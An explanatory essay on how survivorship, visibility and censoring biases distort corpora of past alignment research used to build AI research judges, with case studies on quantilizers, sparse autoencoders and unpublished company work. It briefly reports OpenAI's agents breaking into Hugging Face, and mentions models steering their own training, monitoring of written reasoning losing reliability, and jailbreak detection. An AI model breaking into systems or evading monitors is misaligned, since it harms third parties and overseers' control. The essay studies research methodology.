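# Survivorship and visibility bias in collections of past alignment research

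## What an AI research judge learns from past work

An AI research judge is a model that scores or ranks research proposals, methods or results. Developers can train or test such a judge on a corpus of past projects with known outcomes. Every corpus omits some projects, rarely at random. Projects that lasted or succeeded are more likely to be included, which causes survivorship bias. So are projects that were public and noticed, which causes visibility bias. Either bias can mislead a judge about what good research looks like and how often research works. Both matter a good deal in AI alignment, a young field in which laboratories want AI systems to take over more and more of the research.

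### Alignment research and the wish to automate it

Alignment research aims to get an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) puts it in *An Alien Mind*. This includes getting the AI to pursue the goal someone gives it, but Pachocki considers it more important in the long run to get it to hold to good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on particular systems, such as auditing their training data.

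The reason to automate any of this is speed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI already has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that it will help solve alignment.

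The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument at length in a 2025 essay. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, they will probably run out of time to make AI safe. An AI that did alignment research as well as the best human experts would help close the gap. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks humans could build the superintelligence unaided should think they could build this AI too.

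The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, calls this close to the worst possible plan. He argues that alignment touches everything, so an AI could get it wrong while meaning well, and mistakes would grow as each system shaped the next. Carlsmith, who favours trying, also lists many ways to fail. One is a shortage of data. The field has few examples of good alignment research and few experts who can grade it, so each missing example matters more.

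### Work that no test can score

Some alignment work comes with a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then set similar agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief).

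Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem because it has a single objective score, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Carlsmith distinguishes fields by how people check the work in them. In some, they check whether a number went up. In ordinary empirical science, they interpret experiments, make predictions and run more experiments, and they have a decent record of eventually getting it right. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, often without ever settling the question. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, but some of it is conceptual, such as deciding which threats to plan for or whether the evidence is enough to establish safety.

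Bowkis and colleagues (2026) stress another difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Most sciences recover from bad judgment because later work exposes it. In alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. Somebody therefore has to judge the work accurately before release, without a conclusive test.

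Judging research becomes a bigger job as ideas become easier to produce. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them, and at OpenAI people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. An AI research judge would make some of those decisions, and its developers need a standard to measure it against. They can ask experts which proposals they prefer, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did in *TASTE*, but experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Past outcomes seem more reliable. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research that people completed after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), because the answer exists and the model cannot simply remember it. However, such answers exist only for problems that somebody finished and reported.

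### Features of success and the base rate

Suppose ten teams each try to detect lying from a model's internal activity, and two succeed. A judge trained on all ten projects can learn which features are associated with success. Perhaps the two successful teams tested their detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and the other eight did not. The judge can also learn the base rate, the share of projects that succeed, which here is one in five.

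Suppose that only two of ten teams succeed, and only those two write papers. The judge has no failed attempts to compare them with, so anything the two papers have in common, such as the choice of model or the style of the introduction, appears to be associated with success, even if all ten teams did it. The success rate in the corpus is also 100%, although the actual rate is 20%.

To choose the better of two proposals, a judge mostly needs to know which features distinguish stronger proposals from weaker ones. To decide whether a single proposal is worth six months of somebody's time, it also needs to know roughly how often such proposals succeed. Training on pairs cannot teach it this rate. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a model trained on 6,000 pairs of past ideas to predict which idea in each pair does better on a set of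 benchmarks. Every pair has a winner and a loser, so half the ideas win regardless of how often ideas in the field succeed.

### From a project to a training example

A project becomes a training example in four steps. Somebody writes it down, somebody makes it public, a collector notices it and adds it to the corpus, and a grader gives it a hindsight label, which is a grade based on what happened afterwards. Projects can drop out at any step.

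The most ordinary work goes unrecorded, such as ideas dropped within an afternoon and crashed runs that nobody repeated. Finished papers also seldom record a project's wrong turns or why the team gave up on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on the logs of completed projects, including meeting notes, intermediate documents and code, which is a good idea where those logs exist. Automated research could keep better records than people do. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training began. The system froze that text before any result came in and posted it with the score, so methods that failed left the same kind of record as methods that succeeded.

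Published research leaves out work that researchers or their employers keep private. A team may see little point in writing up a null result for outsiders. A company may withhold a method to protect trade secrets or security, and OpenAI says it weighs transparency about its research against both concerns.

Public work is lost during noticing and collecting when it is missing from the places the collector looks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) relied on Papers with Code, a website that listed papers beside their benchmark results, so its collection left out any paper for which nobody had entered a result there. The collectors copied the records shortly before the site shut down, and if they had tried slightly later, they would have needed another source.

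Projects drop out at the labelling stage when nobody can say how they turned out. The work may be too recent, or graders may disagree and the collector may discard the case to keep the labels clean, which leaves fewer hard cases in the corpus.

A project's inclusion probability is the chance that a project of its kind gets through all four steps. The steps come in order, but the project's outcome can affect all of them, because people often know roughly how a project went before they decide whether to write it up.

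### Survivorship bias, visibility bias and wrong labels

The target population is every project the judge should assess correctly, whether or not it left a public record. For a judge that screens proposals inside a laboratory, that includes projects the laboratory would start and drop within a week. The sampling frame is the list from which the collector draws. For example, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 proposals from submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A collector could take every submission on such a list and still miss the projects that never led to a submission.

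Survivorship bias is error that arises because work that lasted or succeeded is more likely to be in the corpus, and visibility bias is the same kind of error for work that was public and noticed. Losing one project in ten at random would shrink the corpus but cause neither bias, because every project would be equally likely to be lost.

Wrong labels are a separate problem from selection. If a perfect grader corrected every label in the corpus, the error caused by wrong labels would disappear, but any error caused by selection would remain because the missing projects would still be missing. For example, a sound paper might have no citations. If the corpus contains the paper but marks it unsound for lack of citations, the label is wrong. If the collector never found the paper because nobody cited it, that is visibility bias, which regrading the corpus can't fix.

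Survivorship bias and visibility bias can affect the same case in opposite ways. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The theory failed, so survivorship bias should make work like it rarer in a corpus, but its fame keeps it in histories of physics. A corpus can therefore contain well-known failures and still have far too few failures overall. The failures it does contain are also unusual because they attracted a lot of attention before they collapsed, so a judge that learns from them may not recognise the kind that fails within weeks and gets little attention.

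Visibility bias can also leave successful work out of a collection. If a student posts a working method on a personal web page and nobody looks, the method won't be collected. Enough losses of this kind would make research look less fruitful than it is, so it would be a mistake to assume that missing work always failed.

Private projects that worked are harder to see from outside, though companies sometimes hint at them. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier OpenAI model and is the first to benefit from some important advances the company had been working on for a long time, but the essay doesn't describe those advances. The projects behind them survived inside OpenAI, so a corpus built from the company's own records could include them. A public corpus can at most record that something worked, which is slight evidence of how often projects succeed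 but no help in identifying the features of successful ones.

### What counts as success

All of this assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure. In alignment research, "success" could mean at least four things: the result held up when others checked it, developers adopted the method, later work built on it, or the risk from AI fell.

Suppose all ten lie-detection teams do publish. Two of the detectors still work when other people test them, four of the papers lead to further research, and one company installs a detector. The base rate is then 20%, 40% or 10%, depending on which of these counts as success, and nobody knows how many of the ten made the world safer. Success by one measure doesn't guarantee success by another. Researchers can build for years on a result that later turns out to be wrong, and a company can adopt a method that works for reasons its inventors misunderstood.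 The unread result on the student's web page is a success if success means that the result holds up, but a failure if it means adoption or influence.

Existing datasets mostly rely on what can be counted, such as benchmark results and reviewers' soundness scores. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses journals' publication decisions. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, while acknowledging that this measure may be flawed.

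A single piece of work can be a success in one sense and not in another. The method that did best in Anthropic's weak-teacher experiment carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which is decent evidence that the result held up. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The company cautions that this was an early trial of one idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is harder to judge. Pachocki counts it as concrete progress on alignment and also as key to training the early AI assistants. It is among the field's clearest successes by adoption and influence, but whether it lowered risk depends on how one weighs better-behaved assistants against the faster progress they helped bring about.

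Most people presumably want alignment research to reduce risk, but that is the hardest kind of success to turn into a label. Nobody can release a dangerous system to see whether a safeguard would have stopped it, so researchers use proxies such as honesty tests and then argue about what those prove.

Labels on past work can also become outdated. Researchers at OpenAI have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but Pachocki now reports that they can rely on it less and less. Whole groups of labels can change at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a set of safety papers that all assume a model cannot steer its own training. If a later model learns to do so, the papers fail together, and the share graded as holding up would fall from nearly all the year before to almost none the year after.

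## Research agendas that were abandoned

A corpus can miss whole agendas as well as single projects. An agenda is a line of research across several papers or people with a common method or aim, such as training AIs to debate each other in front of a human judge. When an agenda ends, its last projects are often never written up, and a collector may rate all of its earlier work lower. Whether the lower rating is fair depends on why the agenda ended.

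### Why agendas end

Someone can refute an agenda by showing that its central claim is false or its method doesn't work. An agenda can also stall, meaning its researchers stop making progress although nobody has shown the problem is insoluble. It can lose its researchers or its funding. Other researchers can absorb it and continue the work under a different name. Or it can lie dormant until someone has a reason to resume it.

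Only refutation clearly means the idea failed. A stall is some evidence against the idea, though perhaps only against trying it at that time or with those people. The other endings are very weak evidence about whether the idea was any good.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth describes how stalling leads easy agendas to outlive hard ones, regardless of which matter more. In his example, Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises after a few months that she has no traction, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. One critic replied that much of this is sensible prioritising, because people should work on problems they can make progress on. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Even so, an agenda's survival mainly shows that it was tractable, and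 Alice probably never wrote up what she learned about the hard problem.

An agenda can lose its people and money while the work is going well, as happened at Coordinal Research, a start-up that built a platform for automated safety research. In early 2026, its agents' average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 means matching a reference solution, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month. By then its founder had parted with two successive cofounders and was burned out, and a funder later turned down a $1 million budget. AI companies' own tools also kept catching up with what Coordinal was building. A grader who saw only that Coordinal had wound down might conclude that automating safety research didn't work, when part of the trouble was that larger companies were doing it too.

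### Ideas that people "approximately abandoned"

In a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, someone asked which alignment ideas the field had approximately abandoned, and offered a list. These were among the entries:

- **Impact measures** penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires.
- **Quantilizers** pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one.
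- **CIRL** (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) treats the person and the AI as partners in a game. Both want what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the AI has to learn by watching and asking.
- **Microscope AI** would have people study what a trained model has learned, instead of letting the model act.

Another contributor added HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an imagined setup in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

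Somebody immediately asked whether the list covered ideas the field had been right to abandon, or only ideas it seemed to have abandoned. It covered the latter. People who replied then disputed much of the list, and none of them pointed to a refutation.

One contributor agreed that people had largely dropped CIRL but still thought it was basically the right idea. It breaks easily when the AI starts with a wrong model of how people behave, so the agenda seems to have stalled. Another contributor thought microscope AI would come back as soon as a laboratory faced a training run that looked dangerous and that it didn't know how to control, which would make the agenda dormant. A third thought microscope AI was already in use, because models now write code and formal proofs that people can inspect. This stretches the term, since the original plan was to extract knowledge from the model's internals.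 No contributor defended impact measures, but that doesn't show whether they failed or went out of fashion.

At least one later project drew on HCH. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an edition of an annual survey of the field, describes a project with one to ten people and $55,000 in announced funding that aimed to have an AI work out its own objective in the manner of HCH.

The 2024 edition described myopia, training an AI to care only about its immediate step, as an idea that companies now follow by accident. They often end a training episode after a single reply, so the model has no reason to manipulate the next one. But some myopic training is deliberate. The following year's edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists MONA, a Google DeepMind method that combines short-sighted training with a human overseer's approval.

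An active research agenda can look abandoned because its name has changed. In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which involved having a model reason in English and checking that reasoning for signs of danger. The 2024 review moved it to a list of agendas without public output. Arb Research found researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishing on much the same thing a year later, under the name chain-of-thought monitoring. A collector who searched for the old name would record the agenda as abandoned, although OpenAI came to rely heavily on its central idea.

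### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

Of the agendas listed here, quantilizers have the best claim to have survived under another name. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an AI pursues a flawed goal. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action will tend to find actions that score well because the scoring is wrong. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws at random from what remains. If q is 0.01, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what the careful person might have done. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

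This gives a guarantee that is easy to prove. Write γ(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the chance of each surviving action by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

If each action has a harm of zero or more, multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. For example, if the careful person would cause some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous and the scoring is completely wrong about them.

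The KL penalty comes from the training of language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many of them subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If π₀ is the reference model, π the new one and r(y) the score of an answer y, the training maximises

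E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Both averages are over the new model's answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely those answers have become, and β sets how strongly to penalize that drift. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). High-scoring answers gain weight, and an answer the reference model would never give still has zero probability.

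A contributor to the thread called this a more elegant version of quantilization and said the field had arrived at it entirely by accident, because without the penalty the models' output became incoherent. Both methods do start from a distribution that people have some reason to trust and then optimise within limits. But the discovery was only partly accidental. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, they also wanted the penalty to keep the model near the kind of text on which its scores were reliable, a concern very close to Taylor's.

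The guarantee mostly fails to carry over, however, because the KL penalty limits the average drift and a quantilizer limits the drift of every single action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its base distribution of log 100, or about 4.6. Suppose a language model drifts by the same 4.6, and the scoring mistakenly gives an enormous reward to a disaster that the reference model would cause one time in a million. The model can spend its whole allowance on that one answer. If p is its new probability and ε = 10⁻⁶ the old one, then

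p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) = log 100,

which gives p ≈ 0.38. The quantilizer causes the disaster at most once in 10,000 tries, and the language model causes it in more than a third of them.

Developers could restore the guarantee by capping the scores. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely, so keeping R/β below 4.6 would give the same hundredfold limit. This would rule out enormous mistaken rewards, but the penalty would be strong enough to hold the model back on ordinary tasks too.

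The same contributor pointed out that repeated training can let a model drift a long way in small steps if each stage measures drift only from the previous one. Even true quantilizers would have this problem, because three stages that each allow a hundredfold increase in probability together allow a millionfold increase, enough to make the one-in-a-million disaster a certainty. A company that adopted the penalty to keep its models fluent also has no particular reason to continue using it once they are fluent without it.

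The field adopted the general form of quantilizers, which limit optimisation around a trusted starting point, but lost most of the safety property that had made them worth proposing. Even so, the proposal seems to have been promising in 2016, and calling it a dead end would be too harsh. Crediting it with the success of the KL penalty would be too generous, because the KL penalty has its own history.

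### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders left a far better record. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry, called a latent, would correspond to a concept people can understand. According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, two teams, at the start-up Conjecture and at Anthropic, invented the technique in 2023. It quickly became very popular.

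In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving away from fundamental research on SAEs. To see whether SAEs could help with a task that people care about for other reasons, they had tried using them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying). They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They compared the SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's activity at a given point.

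The team had thought that a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

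The experiment refuted less than it seems to. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probe. On this view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few concepts. The team replied that its decision had never rested on this one result. Several other practical uses had failed as well, SAEs had known defects such as missing concepts, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team argued that finding a use for SAEs shouldn't have been so hard if the technique was as good as people hoped. That is a reasonable argument for moving staff, but it doesn't prove that SAEs don't work. Smith and colleagues said they weren't committing to giving up on SAEs and still found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

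Another group, which shared two members with the DeepMind team, reached a similar result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs on the tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, though they didn't rule out other uses. According to their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked good at first, but the advantage vanished once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. A team that stopped at the first stage would have had a positive result to publish, which may partly explain why published negative results on the practical use of SAEs were scarce before 2025.

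The DeepMind team could easily have published nothing about its change of direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it spent the first half of 2024 improving scores whose value was doubtful, and that he learned little from it. The 2025 announcement was a collection of notes that the team didn't think suitable for a paper, so a corpus of conference papers would have missed it. Because the team did publish, outsiders can see which hope failed, how strong the evidence was and what might change the researchers' minds, none of which they can learn about impact measures from a list of past research.

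In December 2025 the company returned to the agenda and released a large new set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents as a way to accelerate safety research. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), attributes the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complicated behaviour. All six of its authors had signed the announcement in March. Work on SAEs had also continued elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variety of SAE from its fellowship programme. A collection completed in the summer of 2025 could have listed SAEs as a failure and cited the March announcement as evidence.

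### The Graveyard

Arb Research lists the agendas it knows to be inactive under the heading "Graveyard". In 2025 the list had two entries, in a review that covered about 70 agendas.

Neither of the two agendas listed as abandoned looks like a refuted idea. One is half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, including its work on JEPA, a design in which a model learns by predicting an abstract summary of missing data instead of the data itself. Yann LeCun, the main advocate of this approach, left Meta to pursue it at his own company. The other is the science of evals, or research into how to test AI systems properly, and its entry links to work that may continue it.

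Three organisations appear on a separate list because they were active but published no safety research that year. One was Coordinal, which wound down a few months later.

The Graveyard in the 2024 review is longer, but it mostly lists closed institutions and people who changed jobs. It includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the agent-foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a note that some of that team still work on alignment elsewhere. It also includes David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, although the same review lists his laboratory as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

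The strangest entry is "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'". That team set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. A reader objected that OpenAI had lost the team as well as the name, since its leaders had left and the company didn't seem to be producing any work towards the team's goal. A reviewer answered that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed. OpenAI still wants an automated researcher.

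Two Graveyard entries a year seems far too few. One reviewer estimates that the field's active agendas changed completely between 2018 and 2023. If 70 agendas turned over in five years at a steady pace, about 14 would end each year. Some of the difference must come from the way the list works. The reviewers split and merge agendas every year, so one can be absorbed into another without being added to the Graveyard. They also rely on public information, so they know little about what happened to private work such as MIRI's research directions from 2017. A collector who treated the Graveyard as the field's record of failure would conclude that alignment agendas rarely fail.

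### Agendas that are still running

Some agendas have no outcome because they haven't ended. If an agenda began three years before the corpus closes and is still going, its duration is what statisticians call censored, meaning we know only that it is at least three years.

Leaving out agendas that are still running can badly distort the measured success rate. Suppose that ten agendas start every year, of which five fail after one year and five succeed after five. The true success rate is 50%. A collector who looks at the agendas that began one, two, three and four years ago, and keeps only those that have finished, gets 20 failures and no successes. Going back ten years gives 50 failures and 30 successes, or 38%, which is still too low. The estimate is low because successes take longer than failures in this example, and it would be too high if failures took longer. Counting every running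 agenda as a success helps only if they all go on to succeed, which the collector doesn't know.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have a standard way to estimate lifetimes. For each year, they calculate the share of patients still being followed at the start of that year who died during it. Someone last known to be alive after three years is included in the calculations for those three years only. This method would work for the lifetimes of agendas too, but it can't show whether long-running agendas tend to succeed until some of them have finished.

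Censoring matters more in a young and growing field. Arb Research estimates that technical AI safety grows by around 20% a year. If the number of new agendas has long grown at that rate, about 42% of all agendas ever started began within the last three years. Alignment agendas also rarely have a clear end date. A clinical trial records the day a patient dies, but an agenda usually just stops producing visible work, and a year without any might mean that everyone has left or that someone is writing a long paper. An agenda can also revive after such a gap, as SAEs did within nine months. A label given to an agenda in hindsight therefore needs a date and preferably a reason.

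### Agendas that last

A list of live agendas is also biased toward long-lived ones, even if it is complete and every entry is correct. Suppose that 20 agendas start every year, ten that will last one year and ten that will last nine. On any given day, the list contains the ten short-lived agendas that started in the past year and the 90 long-lived ones that started in the past nine. Long-lived agendas make up 90% of the list, although they are only 50% of those that started. The average lifetime is five years among the agendas that started and 8.2 among those on the list. This is length-biased sampling, in which an agenda's chance of being on the list on a given day is proportional to how long it lasts.

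An agenda may be missing from the list because it succeeded. A problem solved within a year drops off as quickly as an idea refuted within a year. The list over-represents work that can go on for a long time, which includes deep problems with steady progress and, if Wentworth is right, easy problems that never stop producing tangible results.

A survey that covers a whole year instead of a single day reduces the bias a little, because it includes any agenda that was active at some point in the year. A one-year agenda could then have started at any time in a two-year window, and a nine-year agenda at any time in a ten-year window. The long-lived share falls from 90% to 83%. Pooling ten annual editions and counting each agenda once lowers it to 63%. If the short-lived agendas produced something reviewers could see while they lasted, as this calculation assumes, a collector can learn more about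 them from many old surveys than from one very thorough new survey.

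## Research that was never made public

Researchers can use old surveys to find agendas that have been forgotten, but not agendas that outsiders never saw. Much alignment research happens inside AI companies, which decide what to release, and at least one nonprofit kept most of its work private for years. Outsiders know about the unreleased work mainly from the people who did it, and their accounts conflict.

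### Testimony from inside the companies

In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered in an online discussion that the company had published most of its research relevant to existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 survey of the question, quotes both.

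French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was talking about all safety work, and had seen more of it go into practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than into theoretical ones such as power-seeking. Gao said that the unpublished work was mostly practical and that OpenAI did little research on existential risk. Suppose 10 of 100 safety projects concern existential risk, and OpenAI publishes eight of those and 20 of the other 90. Then 72% of its safety work would be unpublished, but only 20% of its work on existential risk. The missing work would matter much more to someone using the corpus to judge safety work in general than to someone judging only existential-risk research.

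Neither of them offered a count. Willison (2025) points out in *Reflections on OpenAI* that French-Owen had spent just over a year at OpenAI, while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. French-Owen therefore probably saw only part of what went on there.

Their colleagues disagree more sharply about pressure not to publish. Gao had never felt any when writing about existential risk. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, had felt it on a few projects. Gao then conceded that other people might well have a harder time because they were less willing to ignore the company's incentives. A former policy researcher says in *On closed-door AI safety research* that getting approval had become more work over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. But another former employee recalled that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. These people worked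 on different things at different times, so a project's chance of becoming public probably depended a lot on who ran it and when.

The same author asked two Anthropic researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at some commercial cost, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up.

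Google DeepMind has the strictest reported publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several staff members before publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never got permission. The rules cover the kind of model that most current safety research is about, though they weren't aimed at safety research in particular, and the company released its large set of sparse autoencoders that December.

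Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, confirmed the general trend in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure prevented companies from sharing some research as openly as before. He called this a shame, but understandable.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

Later in 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators examine their systems from within, which could make more private evidence public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that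 this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand narrow redactions. METR may object to those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Newer partners, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and need permission to publish. METR's terms are much better for someone collecting past research, because a visible redaction at least shows where something is missing.

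Redactions can still remove the most important information, since a company's trade secrets are often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. An editor can also change the impression a report leaves without altering its findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the resulting report and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions remained, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*.

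In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his job. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns and pointed to its many publications on monitoring AI. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but on either account OpenAI's remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they share.

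### What counts of papers leave out

If testimony can't settle how much companies withhold, counting their papers might help. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and none were about controlling AIs that might be misaligned.

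*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted much more broadly. It added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, covered January 2020 to March 2025, and included research on the harms of AI systems already in use. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, and 383 of those came from companies. Most of the difference between 80 and 383 comes from what each team set out to count.

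Neither figure can show what share of research went unpublished, because a count of papers doesn't show how many projects there were. Eighty papers could come from 100 projects if companies publish 80% of their work, or from 800 if they publish 10%. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses unpublished research, so they also looked at companies' incentives to work on each topic. Those incentives suggest where private work is likely, but not how much of it there is.

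Unpublished research also distorts comparisons between topics, because some are easier to publish on than others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to release, whereas attackers could learn from some robustness research how to defeat a company's defences. If companies published 80% of their interpretability projects and 25% of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers would come from about 24 projects and the ten robustness papers from 40. Companies would then be doing more work on robustness, despite publishing fewer papers on it. The absence of papers on controlling misaligned AIs is just as ambiguous, because the companies may not have been working on the problem or may not have been publishing their work.

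Trends in the number of published papers can also be misleading. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and thought commercial secrecy might be one cause. But an embargo can cause a fall just by delaying papers, even if all of them are eventually published. If a company finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and introduces a six-month embargo on 1 January, it will publish 50 that year and 100 the next.

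Even counts of published papers are unreliable. Delaney and colleagues missed some relevant papers in the first version of their study because of faulty code, an error they later corrected. The main database that Strauss and colleagues used had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They also seem to have missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

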